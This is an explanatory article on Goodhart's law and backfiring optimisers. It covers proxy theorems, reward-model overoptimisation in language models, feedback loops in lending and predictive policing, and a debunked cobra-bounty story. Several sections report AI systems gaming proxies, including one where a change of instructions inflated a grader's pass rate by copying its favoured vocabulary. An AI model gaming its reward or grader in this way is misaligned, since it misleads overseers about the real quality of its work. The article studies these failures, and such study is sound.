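# Can an optimising system increase the problem it is meant to reduce?

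## What does it mean for a system to increase the problem it targets?

An optimiser is any process that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on a stated measure. Route-planning software is an optimiser, and so is the algorithm that decides which post a social media user sees next. An office that keeps adjusting a cash reward until its monthly returns look right is also an optimiser, even if it uses no computer. Organisations usually use such systems to reduce something they regard as a problem, such as congestion, crime or abusive posts. Since the late 1960s, writers at first in psychology and economics and later in computer science have argued that the measure can improve while what it is meant to track gets worse. In the extreme case, the problem ends up larger than if nobody had acted.

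Much milder disappointments often go by the same name as that extreme case, so the vocabulary needs some care.

### The terms, in a care home

A care home manager might buy scheduling software because residents fall too often. Each morning, the software works out which residents the staff should help to walk, which should stay seated and where the night staff should stand. It compares thousands of possible plans and picks the one with the fewest predicted entries in the home's accident book.

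The software is the optimiser. The falls are the target problem, meaning the condition in the world that a system's makers or operators said it would reduce. The number of entries in the accident book is the proxy, the measurable quantity that the software lowers in place of what people care about. The true goal is what the residents and their families care about, which here is something like old people moving about safely, and no book records it directly.

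The manager may also impose constraints, which limit what the optimiser may do, how hard it may search, or how far other quantities may drop. For example, the manager could require every resident to walk for twenty minutes a day. Without this rule, the optimiser will eventually find that it can reduce falls by keeping residents in their chairs.

The baseline is the hardest of these to pin down. It is how bad the problem would have been without the system, or under a named alternative such as the old paper rota. Nobody ever observes it, so people often use last year's figure instead, which can be badly misleading. *Reforms as Experiments*, by the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), examines one such case. After a record 324 road deaths in 1955, Connecticut's governor ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the programme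 with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that governments tend to crack down after exceptionally bad years, which are usually followed by more ordinary ones whatever anybody does, so at least part of the drop would have happened anyway. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some real effect only after comparing Connecticut with four similar states over several years. Similarly, a useful system that arrives after an unusually quiet year will seem to have made the problem worse.

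### Shortfall, overshoot and backfire

Suppose the home would have had 100 falls this year without the software, and 50 with the best possible plan. If it has 75 with the software, the software has fallen short of the best plan and the manager may reasonably want the money back, but there were still 25 fewer falls than there would have been without it.

In overshoot, the problem first shrinks and then partly returns. The software posts someone near the bathrooms at night, and actual falls drop to a rate of 60 a year. The manager then lets it search for longer and through stranger plans. Staff record only the falls they see, so some of the best-scoring plans keep staff away from the places where people fall. Recorded falls keep dropping while actual falls climb back to a rate of 85. This second stage is overoptimisation, in which further gains on the proxy make the true outcome worse. The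 residents would have done better if the manager had stopped in the spring, but they still fall less than they would have without the software.

If the same process continues until falls reach 115 a year, the home has a backfire. In a backfire, the final level of the problem, P, is above the baseline, B, and the system caused the excess. In both shortfall and overshoot, P ends below B. For much of the year, overshoot and backfire would look identical on the manager's wall chart, since falls drop and then rise in both, and the manager couldn't tell them apart unless the chart showed B.

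A system can also reduce the problem it targets while failing at its true goal. If a plan keeps every resident seated all day, hardly anyone falls, but after some months some residents can no longer walk. Most families would call that a disaster, and the twenty-minute rule exists to prevent it. The plan has not backfired, though, because falls have gone down.

### Harms and numbers that resemble backfire

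The residents who lose the use of their legs have suffered a side effect, which is damage to something other than the target problem. Campbell found side effects in Connecticut too. Driving on a suspended licence rose markedly among arrested drivers, and there were weaker signs that judges had grown more lenient because the penalties were so harsh. These effects matter in judging whether the crackdown was worthwhile, but they do not show that it increased road deaths, the problem it targeted.

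Displacement moves the problem somewhere else. Suppose the software shifts staff from the east wing to the west wing, and the west wing then has 20 fewer falls and the east wing 20 more. A manager responsible only for the east wing would see an increase, but the total for the home would be unchanged. If the east wing had 30 more falls instead, the home's total would rise by 10, which would be a backfire. Whether the software increased the problem therefore depends on which part of the home the operator meant to cover, so an evaluator has to establish that before counting falls.

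The third possibility is that only the measurement has risen. Suppose the home has 100 falls in a year and staff detect 40% of them, which gives 40 entries in the accident book. The next year the home installs bed sensors along with the software. Falls drop by 20% to 80, but the home now detects 70% of them, so the number of entries rises by 40% to 56.

The number of recorded incidents equals the number of true incidents multiplied by the share detected. If detection rises from 40% to 70%, recorded falls will increase unless real falls drop by more than about 43%. A drop in detection can also hide a backfire. If falls rise from 100 to 120 and overstretched staff notice only 30% of them, the book shows 36 entries instead of 40, and the manager can report a 10% improvement.

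Something close to this happened in Chicago when Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police. Campbell found that recorded thefts of goods worth less than $50 rose sharply under Wilson, who had predicted the rise because his reforms included honest record-keeping. Recorded killings, which are harder to omit, barely changed. Campbell recommended using several measures whose flaws are independent. In the care home, that might mean checking the accident book against hospital admissions for broken hips.

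### From Campbell to the cobra

Campbell also warned in 1969 that once officials used such figures to guide their decisions, the figures would tend to become the goal of social action in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate. By the mid-1970s he had strengthened this warning into what people now call Campbell's law: the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching programme in Texarkana paid private contractors by their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers.

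The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of his own encyclopaedia entry, explains that in the early 1970s central banks hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each bank targeted the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalled meaning this as a "humorous, throwaway line". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

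Neither version implies backfire. If a central bank's target stops tracking inflation, the bank can no longer use it as a guide, but inflation may end up higher or lower than it would otherwise have been, or about the same. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity itself, but it doesn't imply that the activity ends up below its baseline either.

The claim that the problem itself grows became popular through a story about cobras. Siebert (2002) named the "cobra effect" in *Der Kobra-Effekt*, a German book on errors of economic policy first published in 2001. In the usual telling, British officials in Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, and people start to breed cobras for the money. When the officials find out and cancel the bounty, the breeders release their stock, leaving the city with more cobras than before. If this happened, the bounty backfired in the full sense.

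The cobra breeding probably did not happen. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, found little evidence for it, and the Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group, has since searched colonial newspapers and government files. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the group reports that the bounties were real. Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872, and its count reached 425,057 snakes in March 1873 alone. That May the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras, apparently because of the cost. Breeding appears in the record only as hearsay and conjecture. An 1873 newspaper item mentioned an allegation of breeding but doubted it, since there were so many wild snakes to catch. In 1877 the Bombay government predicted that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case. The group found no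 breeding operation and no prosecution.

The Bombay government later put the question to naturalists. H. M. Phipson of the Bombay Natural History Society replied in an 1887 letter, which the society published under the heading *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. Phipson called the practice "highly improbable" and had never known cobras to breed in confinement. He thought the rumours came from forest people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched. The letter covers only two districts, and no archive can prove that nobody in India ever raised a snake for the reward. Still, there is no known contemporary evidence that a release left more cobras than before, which is the part of the story that makes it a backfire.

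One official left a careful forecast of how a bounty might fail. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) draws on the papers of an experiment in Bangalore in 1873, where Dr Edward Nicholson paid eight annas a cobra and villagers brought in bags of up to twenty at a time. Nicholson reported that a low reward would not visibly reduce the cobra population, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until there was demand for them. Spending would then have no limit, and the population would end up close to the baseline, with cobras "nearly as plentiful as ever in Bangalore".

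### Two meanings of "strong"

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", which does concern backfire. He based it on overfitting, in which a program that learns from a fixed set of examples gets better at handling new ones for a while, then stops improving and often gets worse, even as its score on the original set keeps rising. In the ordinary version of the law, optimising a proxy eventually stops improving the goal. In Sohl-Dickstein's version, continuing to optimise the proxy can leave the goal much worse than doing nothing would have. He extended the idea to school testing and cash bonuses for scientific publications, though he acknowledged that such examples might be facile. They are analogies, and each would need evidence about its own baseline.

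The word "strong" has since gained a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, grouped together all cases in which people use a metric until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which overoptimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. Which case applies depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and, in the models that *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reviews, on what the proxy leaves out.

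Further optimisation does harm if it makes the result worse than the point already reached, even if the result is still better than the baseline. In the care home, for example, falls rose again from 60 to 85 a year but stayed below the baseline of 100. Only some of the strong cases must end in backfire. The clearest is the one that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls catastrophic, in which the expected value of the goal decreases without limit and so must eventually drop below any baseline.

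### Why recommender systems are a disputed case

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Many social media companies use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or linger. Researchers often compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. People often cite these systems as optimisers that made things worse. The first difficulty in assessing that claim is establishing what the companies had said they would improve.

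The stated aim of a ranking system varies between companies and over time. A system may be meant to save users from sifting through hundreds of posts, to reduce clickbait, or, as Facebook said of its 2018 ranking change, to encourage meaningful exchanges between people. Suppose an experiment finds that engagement-based ranking raises affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. That result is evidence of a backfire if the company introduced the ranking to make users less hostile to one another, but it shows a side effect, perhaps a serious one, if the aim was to save them time.

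A backfire has to be judged against a system's stated aim. Otherwise every side effect of every system would count as one, and the claim that optimisers increase their own target problems would be true by definition. Companies choose their own words, so one that never promises to reduce anything can never be said to have caused a backfire. This is a reasonable concern about blame, but whether a company is to blame for a harm does not depend on whether the harm is called a backfire. Where a company's public aim looks like a cover for another, a critic can name the aim they believe it had, give the evidence for it and test the system against that.

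Each study needs to be matched to a specific statement of what the system was supposed to reduce, including who made it and when, to check whether the study measured that problem or a related one. The choice of baseline also matters. A chronological feed is a good baseline for a question about ranking, but its users are still on the platform, so the comparison doesn't show how the same people would have fared with no feed at all.

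## When does raising a proxy leave the true goal worse than doing nothing?

The care-home software could cut entries in the accident book by keeping residents in their chairs, because the book did not record walking. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically and examines when it leaves people worse off than at the start.

Their model measures the true goal, so an outcome worse than the start counts as a backfire only if the system's makers meant to improve the true goal itself. The model also compares outcomes with the starting state, which assumes that nothing would change without the optimiser.

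### Why the omitted features sink to their lower bounds

The model represents the world as a list of numerical features, and people want more of each one. In the care home, these might include safety from falls, the ability to walk and time spent in company. The true goal, U, rises whenever any feature rises. Resources are limited, so raising any feature also raises a cost, C, such as staff time, which may not exceed a fixed limit. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and the optimiser changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the cost limit allows.

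Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has finished, but an omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Staff still spend ten minutes a day chatting with residents, say, although the proxy covers only safety from falls.
2. Cut the chat slightly. The proxy stays the same, since it doesn't depend on company, and the cost drops.
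3. Spend the time saved on watching for falls. The cost returns to its limit and the proxy rises.
4. The proxy was therefore not yet as high as it could go, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature, however many there are, but only if all the features draw on the same resources. If company took no staff time, cutting it would free no time to use elsewhere, and the proof would fail at the second step.

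A feature at its lower bound is not necessarily a loss, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case where it is the best possible result. Suppose two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, and the true goal is x + 2y. A unit of y adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of x and uses up the same amount of the limit, so the ideal is to have as much y as possible. An optimiser that uses y alone as its proxy reaches this ideal, driving x to its lower bound.

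### How low is the lower bound?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition to prove harm. They assumed that, for any level of the true goal, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. In their second theorem, they prove that this condition holds exactly when any fixed, incomplete proxy can be made arbitrarily harmful by setting the lower bound of an omitted feature low enough.

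In one illustration of the model, a recommender system has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. In the simulation, as the system raises the proxy, the true goal first rises, then levels off and falls below its starting level. The same eventually happens when any other pair of features is used as the proxy.

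If no feature can go below zero and the proxy is a plain sum, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. This is always short of the best possible total of 20, with 5 of each, but it is worse than doing nothing only if the total began above 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagined a system that starts from a chronological or random ranking with high diversity and well-being. That may be true of some real feeds, but in the model it is an assumption, so the simulation isn't evidence about what ranking did to any actual platform.

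The first of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it doesn't guarantee harm in the world as it is. The theorem shows that proxy optimisation would be harmful if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise their result as showing that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off from any starting state, and readers can easily miss this qualification.

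The second objection is that the condition excludes reasonable goals. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, so U never drops below zero. Every state within the resource constraint then has a U of at least zero. The compactness test leaves out the lower bounds on the features, so this set of states extends downwards without limit and the condition fails. But a proxy can do damage even if the damage is limited. Neth shows this by rescaling an unbounded goal to between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The compactness condition then fails, but the proxy leads to the same bad state as before.

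### Neth's two conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions about how much the omitted features matter. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state where the true goal is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. By the first theorem, all the omitted features end at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance the optimiser cannot end at the best state. It could still end at a state much better than the one it started from.

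The Actual Balance condition instead compares the end state with the starting state. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. The optimiser always ends with that feature at its lower bound, so it leaves the true goal worse than at the start.

Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can go below zero. The true goal is x + y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. The true goal is highest at about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

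Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). The table follows the simplest route, where the optimiser uses up spare resources before taking any from beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Cost (limit 20) | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting level | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

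At first, happiness can rise without any loss of beauty, and the true goal comes within a tenth of a point of the ideal. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty at an increasing rate. The loss per unit of happiness is 1.5 units of beauty at (3.58, 3), 4 at (4, 2) and 19 at the corner. Raising the proxy by the last quarter of a point lowers beauty by two points.

Suppose instead that the world starts at (2, 2), where the true goal is 4. There are more spare resources, so the optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which raises the true goal to 6. The optimiser then continues to the same corner, where the true goal is 4.25. It has overshot and lost most of the gain, but the world is still slightly better off than if it had done nothing.

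Minimal Balance holds from both starts because the ideal state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), which scores 6. A state without beauty can score up to 4.25, which is below 6 but above the other start's score of 4.

Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the best possible one, which is about 2.40 from either start. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the starting one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and minus 0.25 from (2, 2), where the final state is better than the start. A planner can use ideal proxy loss to judge how much measuring beauty properly would be worth, and actual proxy loss to decide whether to leave things alone.

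Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. If every state without beauty is worse than the present, and the optimiser will remove all the beauty, little remains to be shown. The condition is also stronger than necessary, because the starting state only has to be better than the one where the optimiser ends up. It is useful because it gives an evaluator something definite to check. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it, the department should expect to end up worse off.

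Neth thinks the condition is often plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and things tend to be the way they are for some reason. This argument is more convincing for a reasonably good department than for one that publishes almost nothing, because the worse the starting point, the harder it is to end up below it, even by optimising a crude proxy.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

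Competition for resources is only one reason a proxy might fail. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest are unlikely to be the very best.

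In the extremal kind, the optimiser pushes the proxy into a range where the proxy's usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so readings near its maximum are a poor guide to how much damage the wind does.

In the causal kind, acting on the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes that relationship. For example, someone who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills may put so many in one windy area that the windmills slow the wind.

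In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure for their own aims, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught pupils the answers to the test. Manheim and Garrabrant give the cobra story as an example, though they call it "supposed".

The regressional kind is the most common and the least dangerous. Suppose the proxy equals the true goal plus random noise, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The expected true goal then rises in a straight line with the proxy, at a rate equal to the goal's share of the total variance. If goal and noise vary equally, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of the true goal on average. The true goal gains less than the proxy does, but its expected value never falls as the proxy rises.

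With other kinds of noise, the true value can start to fall as the proxy rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the very highest proxy scores. This happens because most options with those scores reached them through a huge error.

Even very large errors can't take the average result below the baseline as long as they are independent of the goal. For example, an employer might hire every job candidate who scores above some threshold on a test. If the test's errors are independent of ability, a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one, so those who pass are, on average, at least as good as the whole pool. At worst, the test is useless and the employer might as well have hired at random. The result can be worse than that only if the errors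 are related to the goal, so that whatever raises the score also tends to lower the true value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the errors and the goal are related because happiness and beauty draw on the same resources.

### Measured curves in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported an early and influential measurement of overoptimisation in language models. Developers often tune such models with a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate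 its choices, and optimised a language model against each of them.

They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to raise its scores. In both cases, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

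Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from what it would originally have written. The gold reward was then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it later hurts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage. The size of the language model being optimised mattered little, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

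Both formulas set the original model's reward at zero, so they also give the distance at which the optimised model becomes worse than the original. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Reaching twice the distance can take far more searching, because d grows very slowly with n. If the best result came at n = 10, the formula would predict a result worse than the original model from about n = 740. If the best result came at n = 100, that would take about five million answers to each question, far more than anyone tested. So with a good reward model and this method, an operator could easily search past the best result but would struggle to do worse than the original model. With a poor reward model, a much smaller n would be enough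 to do worse.

Normally distributed noise can't make the curve turn downwards, so Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mostly to the extremal kind of failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

These figures warrant caution. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. The gold reward was a model's score, so the experiment couldn't detect any gap between that score and what people want. The researchers also noted that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

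According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also declines when developers push direct preference optimisation too far, even though this method trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall in quality and examines how far to optimise a proxy, given the number of human comparisons it is based on.

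### Other shapes are possible

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n sampling and similar methods mathematically. They described four possible curves for the true reward: it may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start.

If a model's possible answers are ranked by proxy score, searching harder means picking from higher in the ranking. If true quality improves all the way up, more search always helps. If it declines all the way up, any search does harm. If it improves through most of the ranking but drops near the top, more search first raises true quality and then lowers it.

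With unlimited search, the system returns only the answers that score highest on the proxy. It ends up worse than doing nothing if those answers serve the true goal less well than the model's average answer. As search increases, true quality may fall from its peak but still level off above where it started.

The curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 70th percentiles, or between the 99th and 99.9th. A single random answer is good 21% of the time. The highest-scoring of two answers is good 26% of the time, the highest of ten 11%, the highest of a hundred 54%, and the highest of ten thousand almost never. The curve rises, falls, rises and falls again, so an operator who stops at the first peak may miss a higher one. The limit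 of one turning point does hold if true quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises.

Their experiments used small models. In one, they made the proxy correct for most of 60,000 answers but reversed it among the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, choosing less greedily improved the true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n sampling, starting at about n = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the true reward showed the familiar rise and fall. When a proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, it was best not to use it.

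A proxy can also rise while the true goal stays where it was. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which one AI model graded another's explanations of defects. A change to the written instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new instructions copied vocabulary the grader rewarded. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, but the change did not backfire either.

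### Large harmless errors and small harmful ones

The size of a proxy's error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Wahi points out that a proxy that is wrong by a constant does no harm. If a reward model scores every answer exactly 50 points too high, the answers stay in the right order, and the optimiser chooses the same ones it would have chosen with perfect scores.

In contrast, a small error in the wrong place can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives full credit for reaching the goal and a little credit for reaching a useful stepping stone. Suppose the goal earns M points and the stepping stone earns M/20 for every step spent there. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in a state that earns nothing. If the round trip takes more than 20 steps, the system earns a higher average score per step by staying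 on the stepping stone for ever and never reaching the goal.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a more general result of this kind. For any margin of error in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that margin leads to catastrophe under strong enough optimisation. The proof constructs such a proxy, which the paper describes as not particularly natural, and many other proxies within the same margin would be fine. A small margin of error therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but the result leaves open how often an ordinary proxy would lead to catastrophe.

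### Speed, uncertainty and other people

The theorems about omitted features describe where the optimiser ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In Neth's example, switching the system off once it had used up the spare resources would have given nearly the best possible result. Stopping early is one of several limits that can prevent the harm, provided that somebody can tell when the true goal has started to fall. That might happen after decades with a slow optimiser, or before anybody has looked with a fast one. The fitted curves for language models do estimate how far optimisation can go before the true goal starts to fall, but only for particular models and methods.

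In the basic model, every action also has a known result, which is rarely true of a care home or a social media platform. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, and the theorems still hold under this reading. But expected values leave out some information that people may care about. A policy that is certain to give everyone a moderate amount of happiness and beauty could have the same expected values as a gamble between plenty of both and none of either.

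Finally, only the optimiser changes anything in the model. Nobody games the measure, changes their habits or moves away, so the adversarial kind of failure cannot occur. Neth notes that in practice the true goal might fall because of a natural disaster or somebody else's hostile actions, even while the optimiser was doing some good. A fall below the starting level would then look just like the failure in the theorems, but switching the system off would make things worse.

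## What happens when a system learns from data its own actions produce?

The care home's software learns from the accident book. If it posts more staff near the bathrooms, they will record more of the falls there. Next month's data will make the bathrooms look more dangerous, and the software may send even more staff. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour that determine its next outputs. It can mislead an optimiser even if nobody is gaming the measure.

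### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning methods usually assume that the world would look the same whichever model developers chose. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

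Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's standard interest rate. For each percentage point of default risk that a model predicts, the bank charges extra interest, which raises the actual default rate by half a point. A model trained on old loans predicts 10%, so the bank raises its rates and 15% of the borrowers default. Retrained on those loans, the model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The default rate rises to 18.75% and then 19.4% in the next two rounds, and it approaches 20%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

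The model that predicts 20% is performatively stable, meaning it has the lowest prediction error on the data its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. If the bank adopted it to reduce defaults, it has backfired, since twice as many borrowers default as would at the standard rate. But the model would look accurate on the bank's own data. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

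Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a single stable point, wherever it starts, if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how quickly the slope of that penalty can change as the model or the data change. In the loan example, with squared errors as the penalty, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the prediction's distance from 20%. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of true risk, the predictions would keep climbing until they reached 100%.

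A stable model may not have the smallest errors. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, it would charge everyone the standard rate and only 10% would default. Its average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model and the model with the lowest error are close together when the feedback is weak. With stronger feedback, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

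Accuracy is also a poor proxy for what people want from a prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern in medicine. For example, if doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they didn't receive it, and the prediction will appear correct.

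The loan forecast is self-fulfilling, because acting on it makes it come true. A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes it false. If police respond to a forecast of burglaries with patrols that deter the burglars, the forecast will look wrong, although the system has done what the police wanted. Retraining the model on those quiet weeks may then cause trouble. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens whenever the model gives it less than an even chance, and never happens otherwise. Retraining then switches for ever between predicting a probability of 1 and a probability of 0, and no stable point exists. A police force in this position would withdraw its patrols as soon as they had worked, and the burglars would return.

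### One officer and two districts

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Patrols may prevent crime, but they also discover crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the effect of discovery alone. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls:

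1. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. The other district has no officer, so it adds nothing.

Suppose a visit to either district has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. There is therefore an even chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, purely because of where the officer happened to find the first few crimes.

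With more starting records, the initial split affects the outcome more than chance does. If A starts with 600 records and B with 400, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, A will permanently keep close to 60% of the patrols. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, because the new records arrive in roughly the same proportions as the patrols.

Now suppose the chance of discovering a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. If patrols start evenly split, 52.4% of new records come from B, which matches its share of crime. But those records push B's share of patrols above half, which raises its share of new records again. Ensign and colleagues proved that B will eventually receive all the patrols.

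The proof concerns the long run, and the shift it describes can be very slow. On the average path from an equal start, B's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before it received 90% of the patrols. If B had twice as much crime as A, they would have to grow only 81-fold. The shift can be much faster if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated a version using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on whichever of two districts had more drug crime, although it had only 56.7% of their combined total.

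### Correcting the records

Real systems often also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The table applies their formulas to the two districts, assuming residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.

| Crime rates in A and B | Records used | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
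|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Discovered only | 50% | Random, depending on the starting records |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered only | 52.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered and reported, equally weighted | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered only, corrected | 52.4% | 52.4% |

The correction in the last row discards records. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and crime is equal in both districts, A will produce nine times as many discoveries as B. The police therefore discard 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves the same number from each on average. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

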